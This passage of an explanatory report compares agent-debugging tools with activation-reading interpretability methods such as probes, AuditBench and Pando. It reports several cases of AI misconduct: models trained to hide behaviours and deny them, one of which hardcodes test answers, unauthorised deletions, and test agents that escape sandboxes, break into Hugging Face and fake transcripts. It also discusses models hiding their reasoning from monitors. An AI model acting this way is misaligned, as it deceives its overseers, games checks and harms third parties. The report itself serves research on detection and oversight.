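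Wang and colleagues argue that such products focus on infrastructure and mainly serve developers with considerable technical expertise. This is broadly fair, but Langfuse also tracks quality, and AgentOps offers step-by-step graphs of an agent's execution, according to *Agentops*, a page in the documentation of the multi-agent framework AG2. XAgen's flowchart is therefore not a new idea. The tool differs more in its intended users, who include designers and analysts as well as developers.

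*AgentFixer*, by Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM (2026), points out that observability tools show what happened, but someone still has to decide whether it should have happened. It also describes a trade-off between tools built for one framework, which show more detail but make it harder to switch, and tools based on OpenTelemetry, which work across frameworks but record less about each.

### One failed workflow in XAgen

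One of the workflows in the XAgen test had to write the related-work section of an academic paper and summarise the literature in a table. The researchers deliberately configured it badly, so the table might list only authors, years and links. Suppose this workflow has three agents: a searcher that finds papers, a summariser, and a writer that produces the section and table. A user could investigate as follows:

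1. The user starts the workflow. XAgen converts the terminal log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and highlights each block as it runs.
2. After each task, a judge model compares the output with the task's goal and with any comments people have made. A ring on each block shows its average score over past runs. The writer scores badly, and the judge's rationale is that the table omits the papers' findings.
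3. The user clicks on the summariser and sees that its summaries contain no findings either. In the feedback panel, the user notes that every summary needs one. The judge will take this comment into account in later runs.
4. The user edits the summariser's prompt to ask for each paper's main finding, then runs the workflow again.

In raw logs, the user would have to search pages of text to find the summariser's output. The flowchart makes that search much shorter, but the user still has to think to look upstream. The judge could give the summariser's output a high score if the goal was only to describe each paper in two sentences.

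The fourth step also leaves the interviewees' complaint about waiting largely unresolved. XAgen can replay a past run, but Wang and colleagues describe testing a change by running the workflow again from the start rather than resuming it from the summariser. Checking a change to a ten-minute workflow would still take about ten minutes.

### Which agent caused the failure?

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step failure attribution. A common definition, which *DCFA* (2026) uses, looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have saved the run. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run as it would have gone with step $i$ corrected. The decisive step is then

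$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. In the example, this is the summariser, because a summary with findings would have led to a good table.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. By this definition, the writer agent is responsible, because it could still have looked up the findings in the papers until it finished the table. An engineer could reasonably repair either agent, but a judge model that blamed the summariser would be marked correct on one benchmark and incorrect on the other.

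Automatic attribution is difficult even with a fixed definition. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step. The models used, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old. Newer methods do better than simple prompting. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports a 23.6% improvement in locating failures with its AgentRx framework. But *DCFA*, from September 2026, still describes existing methods as often shallow and less accurate on long traces.

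Wang and colleagues did not measure how often XAgen's judge identified the right agent.

### Eight colleagues and two tasks

The researchers tested XAgen with eight colleagues, four of whom said they had extensive experience developing AI systems. The two tasks were the academic workflow and a workflow for improving a badly designed webpage. Each participant used XAgen in one 20-minute session and raw logs plus AgentOps in another, with the order of tools and tasks balanced across participants. Participants had to find what was wrong and change the configuration to get better outputs.

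Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most. They used the feedback panel less and rated it lowest, partly because 20 minutes left little time to revise a workflow repeatedly. Three said the judge helped them find the agent responsible, and some copied parts of its rationale into their prompts.

Copying the rationale suggests that the judge's output was specific enough to act on, unlike many evaluation scores. The researchers did not report how long participants took to find a fault, how many they found, or whether the final outputs improved after those edits. They plan to measure time and accuracy in a later study, and to remove one feature at a time to see which help.

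The ratings are also weak evidence of preference. Participants judged a tool built by colleagues, and the comparison product was designed mainly for monitoring. Only four participants had less than extensive experience, so the study provides little evidence about whether XAgen works for the less technical users it was meant to serve. Wang and colleagues report no use of XAgen after the sessions, and Adobe Research's page on the paper doesn't mention any.

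### Debugging tools with objective tests

People can prefer a debugging tool that doesn't help them find faults any better. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) showed this at Microsoft with AGDebugger, the tool they present in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can go back, edit a message and continue from there, which is much closer to what the XAgen interviewees wanted. Six people examined one failed run with AGDebugger and another with a version that lacked resets and an overview chart. Five preferred the full tool, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. Participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything.

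Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, because the model's responses varied even without edits. Resets can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email, so AGDebugger would have been of limited help after an agent had deleted a database.

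Hutter and Pradel (2026) obtained a more favourable result with *AgentStepper*, a tool that lets developers pause a coding agent at each model or tool call and see how the code has changed. Six students and six PhD candidates looked for bugs in the programs that ran two such agents, with 12 minutes for each bug. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper, compared with 2 of 12 with raw logs. Hutter and Pradel call the difference statistically significant, but an exact test that treats all 22 attempts as independent is less conclusive. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time.

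The two groups scored almost the same on 14 questions about what another agent had done, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% without. AgentStepper was most useful where it showed something that was hard to see in the logs. In one bug, a file-editing tool reported an edit when the file had not changed, and the list of code changes made this obvious without anyone needing to know why the model had chosen the edit.

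In *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 12 developers reported an average of 3.67 failures in 20 minutes when they used layered summaries of agents' plans and actions, compared with 2.25 when they used plain logs. They also agreed with each other more when using the summaries. But the study had no list of the true failures, so some of the additional reports may have been wrong, and the developers may have agreed partly because they had all read the same summaries. The study also didn't test any repairs.

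The evidence closest to field use comes from Sony, where Kawamura, Waki and Tateno (*PROTEA*, 2026) used their tool on two internal workflows close to production. PROTEA starts from the correct final answer, works backwards to estimate what each agent should have produced, and marks the agents whose outputs fall short. Developers then revised the prompts. Accuracy in checking documents rose from 64.3% to 83.9%, and in a recommendation workflow, the share of cases with a suitable item in the top five rose from 30% to 38%.

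The XAgen test didn't measure improvements like these in the product itself. But no developers worked on the same workflows without PROTEA for comparison, and several rounds of careful prompt revision might have helped anyway. Kawamura and colleagues leave measuring how long a fix takes to future studies.

When an agent at Microsoft's incident-management service fails to diagnose an outage, the on-call engineer often still reads the trace, adjusts the prompt and reruns the agent by hand, according to *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026). The paper's new tool had only reached the proof-of-concept stage at the service.

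### When a tool pays for itself

A team deciding whether to adopt a tool like XAgen has to weigh the time it takes to learn against the time it saves. If onboarding takes $C$ hours and the tool saves $s$ hours per fault, the team breaks even after

$$N = \frac{C}{s}$$

faults. One week of onboarding is about 40 hours. If the tool saves half an hour per fault, the team breaks even after 80 faults. The half hour is an assumption, since none of these studies measured the time saved on a repair, and the result depends heavily on it:

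| Assumed saving per fault | Faults to recover 40 hours | Time at two faults a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 400 | 200 weeks |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 40 weeks |
| 2 hours | 20 | 10 weeks |

A wrong verdict can also waste time. Suppose a judge identifies the right agent 53.5% of the time, as in the best 2025 result. If a correct verdict saves an hour and a wrong one loses half an hour, the average saving is about 18 minutes, and the team breaks even after roughly 130 faults.

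A team that changes frameworks may have to adapt the tool to new logs before it has recovered the time it already spent. The XAgen prototype works with CrewAI, the framework that most of the interviewees used. If a team with two faults a week moved to another framework after 30 weeks, it would have spent 40 hours and saved only 30. Such moves are plausible. AG2's documentation, for example, says that its older package is in maintenance mode and directs users to a new one.

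A new model is less disruptive because the installation still works. But the average scores reflect the old model's behaviour, and the team may need to recheck the judge. If that takes ten hours and the team changes models every 17 weeks, it will break even after 80 weeks instead of 40.

Setting up and learning AgentStepper may also take much less than a week. Hutter and Pradel connected it to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. They didn't report how many hours this took, but if setup and learning took one eight-hour day, saving half an hour per fault would make up for that time after 16 faults.

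The calculation leaves out bugs that a team would miss without the tool. In the AgentStepper test, people with raw logs failed to find the bug in 10 of 12 attempts. If a team would have released an agent with such a bug, the tool's value depends on the damage the bug would have done, which could far outweigh half an hour of an engineer's time.

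## Who can use tools that read a model's activations

XAgen, AgentStepper and the other debugging tools in these tests use an agent's messages and tool calls, so any team that runs its own agent could use something similar. Tools that read activations need access to the model itself. One of the simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations, and at least one large company uses probes in production.

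### How a probe works

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers $h$ for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe turns such a list into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in $w$, then sums the results and a constant $b$. In a real model, $h$ has thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum would be $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, and the score would be $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. That score would raise an alert if the threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.9.

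To train a probe, an engineer collects texts labeled by whether they have the property of interest, runs the model on them and saves the activations. A standard algorithm then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels. The model already computes $h$ whenever it runs, so using the finished probe takes very little extra computation.

A probe detects a property but doesn't explain a decision. A high score means the activations resemble those from the harmful examples used to train the probe, and an engineer would still have to find out why.

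### What a company needs to run one

Suppose the maker of a coding agent wants an alert whenever the agent is about to delete data without permission, as happened at PocketOS. The table shows what the maker would need and who could provide it.

| Requirement | Customer of a closed model | Provider of that model | Company that runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
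| A serving system that exposes activations | No | Yes | Yes, with some engineering |
| Labelled examples | Yes | Only with the customer's help | Yes |
| A threshold | Only if the provider shares the scores | Yes | Yes |
| Someone to handle alerts | Yes | Possibly, as a service | Yes |
| Retraining after each model change | No | Yes | Yes |

The labelled examples would be recordings of the agent just before it deleted something, some where it had permission and some where it didn't. Unauthorised deletions are rare, so the company might have to stage them in a sandbox, and a probe trained on staged deletions may work less well on real ones. When the company changes models, it can reuse the examples but not the probe. The new model's activations have different meanings and may differ in number, so the old weights in $w$ no longer apply.

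Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were closed-model customers. A provider could do most of the missing steps for them without releasing its weights. The customer would upload labelled examples, and the provider would train a probe on them and return a score with each of the model's responses. The customer would choose the threshold and handle the alerts.

The customer would also have to send the provider records of the agent's worst failures, which might include users' data. And the provider would have to maintain a separate probe for each customer's problem, which is less attractive than maintaining one for a problem all its customers share.

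### Google's probes for Gemini

Google runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect a common problem, people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes. Google's cybersecurity experts labelled examples of attacks and of harmless questions about security, and the researchers took other harmless examples from Google's traffic, with personal information removed.

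The simplest probe averages $w \cdot h$ over all the tokens in a prompt, which works badly when the prompt is long. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and 100 of them ask for help with an attack. If $w \cdot h$ is 5 for those 100 tokens and −1 for the rest, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest value instead would give 5, but would also pick up any stray high value among the harmless tokens. One probe that used the highest values wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

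Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They compared it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same texts.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
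| Misses a short attack | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack disguised as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe was nearly as accurate as Flash overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a system that let a prompt through if the probe's score was very low, flagged it if the score was very high, and otherwise let Flash decide. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash led to fewer errors than using either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in these results is large.

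This is good evidence that probes can work in a large product, but the product's owner also trained the model. The probes are designed to detect malicious users, and no malicious user was involved at PocketOS. Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send to the model. They did not test whether a probe could flag a response partway through, which a company would need to stop an agent before it deletes something. The simple probe would probably be a poor choice for agents too, because their traces can be very long.

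### Nine hours of alerts

Even an accurate monitor can create a lot of work when harmful runs are rare. If a fraction $p$ of runs are harmful, and the monitor catches a fraction $r$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 109 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are real. At five minutes each, someone would spend nine hours a day reviewing them. The result is very sensitive to the rate of false alarms:

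| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs | 109 | 9.5 | 9 hours |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs | 19 | 9.5 | 1.6 hours |
| Wrongly flags 1%, then a language model dismisses 90% of false alerts and 10% of real ones | 19 | 8.6 | 1.5 hours |
| Checks each of 50 steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps | 3,960 | 9.5 | 330 hours |

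All these rates are assumptions. The last row also assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent, which gives a harmless run of 50 steps a 39.5% chance ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) of at least one. In practice, false alarms would tend to cluster in the same runs, so the chance would be lower. Still, an error rate that is acceptable for a single prompt can be far too high for an agent that takes many steps. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose a threshold.

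A company could avoid the reviews by making the agent pause and ask its user to confirm, but users who get ten false alarms for every real one may start approving everything. For deletions, a company can intercept the delete command, which doesn't require activations or labelled examples. A probe makes more sense for harm that is hard to recognise from the command, such as an agent changing a test so that faulty code passes.

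### Too few comparisons with simpler methods

Companies that have a model's weights and the staff to handle alerts may still avoid these tools. Orgad and colleagues point out that most of the tools require a deep understanding of model internals and of specialised software libraries. People outside the field often lack this expertise and rarely adopt the tools, especially when simpler alternatives exist.

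Orgad and colleagues also blame researchers' incentives. A researcher can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to do better than others on established benchmarks. Interpretability researchers have no such agreed standard, and they often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. Many also study small models on simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token.

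A practitioner would want to know whether a tool works better than writing a different prompt or asking the model more questions. Researchers have begun to test this.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for using a model's activations to detect a concept in a text and to steer the model to include the concept in its answers. It uses two small open-weight models from Google and sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Methods that need training can use 144 examples per concept.

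The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score for each answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

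| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own activation method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
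| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks activations into thousands of features, which researchers then label, usually with a language model. It needs no labelled examples for training, but it did poorly on both tasks. Its detection score rose to 0.917 when the researchers used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept.

The probe was good at detection, but only slightly better than prompting. A classifier that counted words did almost as well as the probe, perhaps because a language model wrote the texts. An agent that is about to do something harmful may not use any telltale words, so reading activations could have a larger advantage there.

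Prompting was clearly the best method for steering. A team that wants its insurance agent to notice exclusions is therefore probably better off adding a sentence to the prompt, even if the team can access the model's weights.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench understates how well sparse autoencoders perform. They chose and labelled features with the help of post tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Steering with these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, but prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train models to follow prompts, but that gives practitioners no reason to avoid prompting. They also describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and see more promise for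 it in research.

### Finding hidden behaviour

A team can steer a model only if it knows what it wants to change, and an investigator often has to find out what is wrong first. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It tried 16 times with each set of tools.

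The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without reading activations. It used another language model to write varied text openings, which the model under investigation continued without its usual chat format.

The results for tools that read or changed activations depended on how the researchers had trained the models. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents about their behaviour and with the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions. For models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. A tool meant to make models more honest by adding a vector to their activations reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these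 false leads.

Reading activations sometimes helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder that showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. But two tools that didn't read activations led to 15 successes each.

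The investigator also failed to follow up on good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and Rachum and colleagues cite it as a warning for their own planned benchmark. Data scientists had a similar problem when they saw the spike at age 38 and didn't ask where it came from.

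The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind the leading models of late 2026. A stronger one might make better use of the tools, but it might also ask better questions without them. The hidden behaviours were artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to instil them may leave clearer signs in a model's activations than faults that develop naturally. If so, the benchmark was a relatively easy test for tools that read activations.

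### When a model's explanation is wrong

A tool that reads activations may appear to work when the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what investigators learn from activations from what they could learn by asking. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule with up to four conditions. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether anyone is logging its actions, and the estimated risk.

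The researchers trained some models to explain their decision rule correctly, some to give a confident explanation that named the wrong conditions, and some to give no explanation. They gave a language model ten of each model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and asked it to work out the rule. A second language model used the first one's answer to predict further decisions.

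Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of the tool, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new question $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best possible gain in accuracy from adding the tool is limited:

$$0 \le \text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about the answer beyond $D$, $V$ and $X$. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

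In the experiments, when the models explained themselves correctly, asking them for explanations worked at least as well as any tool that read their internals. When explanations were missing or misleading, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. These methods estimate how much the answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular types of tool gave no reliable benefit, because their output mostly reflected the conditions in the question and the values of those conditions rather than which conditions affected the decision.

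Three to five points is a small gain for tools that require the weights, at least in these models. One developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues thought a coding agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time. If that guess is roughly right, reading the agent's reasoning will usually be an easier way for a developer to learn why it acted. A tool that reads activations could help in the remaining cases, but the developer would first have to know which ones they were.

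### The case for continuing

Orgad and colleagues accept that, for many lines of interpretability research, nobody has decisive evidence that the methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort. They still think giving up would be premature, because the field is young and the models it studies took their current form only in the past five years.

Orgad and colleagues mainly argue that solving some problems requires knowing why a model behaves as it does. Hallucinations and biases have persisted as models have grown, and ordinary tests can detect these failures but not explain them. If researchers could find the parts of a model responsible for a fault, they might repair the fault without retraining the whole model and risking new faults elsewhere. The developers of EA's goalkeeper could have used such repairs, because correcting one failure made another worse. Orgad and colleagues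 admit that these repairs are not yet fully practical.

Some interpretability methods have already been useful. In one robotics study, researchers improved a robot by using influence functions to find and remove the demonstrations that made it perform worse. They matched or beat the best previous results with only 33% of the original training data. This required access to both the robot's training data and its model, which a company that uses someone else's model doesn't have.

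The argument about safety is harder to test. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out deception or a hidden backdoor just by observing what a model does, because a model could behave well in every test and behave differently afterwards. The success of black-box tools in AuditBench doesn't refute this, since every model there showed its hidden behaviour in at least some conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

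### Monitoring inside AI labs

Practitioners may increasingly need activations as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

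Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations of harmful behaviour. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is increasingly urgent, and that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Several members of that team also worked on the Gemini probes.

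Investigators who have a model's weights may not use them, even at an AI lab. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). Henry searched the reports by METR and OpenAI and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

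A word search can't prove that nobody examined the model's internals, but METR couldn't even send new questions to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations might have helped to check the transcripts.

But a simpler tool could have limited the damage. OpenAI said that its existing system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, if the system had been running.

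### Do open weights solve the access problem?

In November 2026, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that more American companies were using Chinese models with downloadable weights. Such a company can read the model's activations if it runs the model on computers it controls, whether owned or rented. If it pays a hosting service for the model's answers, the service has the activations, and the company is in much the same position as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic.

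Even if a company has the weights of the model it wants, some tools may not be available for that model. Wu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues chose Google's Gemma 2 partly because other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders for it, and Sheshadri and colleagues used existing ones for Llama. A company that chooses a model for its price and performance might have to train its own autoencoders. Probes don't need an autoencoder, but the company would still need labelled examples, engineers who know how to train a probe, and people to handle the alerts.

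Open weights also let a company fine-tune the model, which worked better for steering in AxBench than any of the activation methods. A team that can read a model's activations could therefore reasonably decide to fine-tune the model instead.

The 17 teams using closed models in Pan and colleagues' study could gain access to activations by switching to an open-weight model, but many chose closed models for their performance. If an open-weight model made more mistakes on a team's task, switching would be worthwhile only if a probe prevented more harm than those extra mistakes caused.
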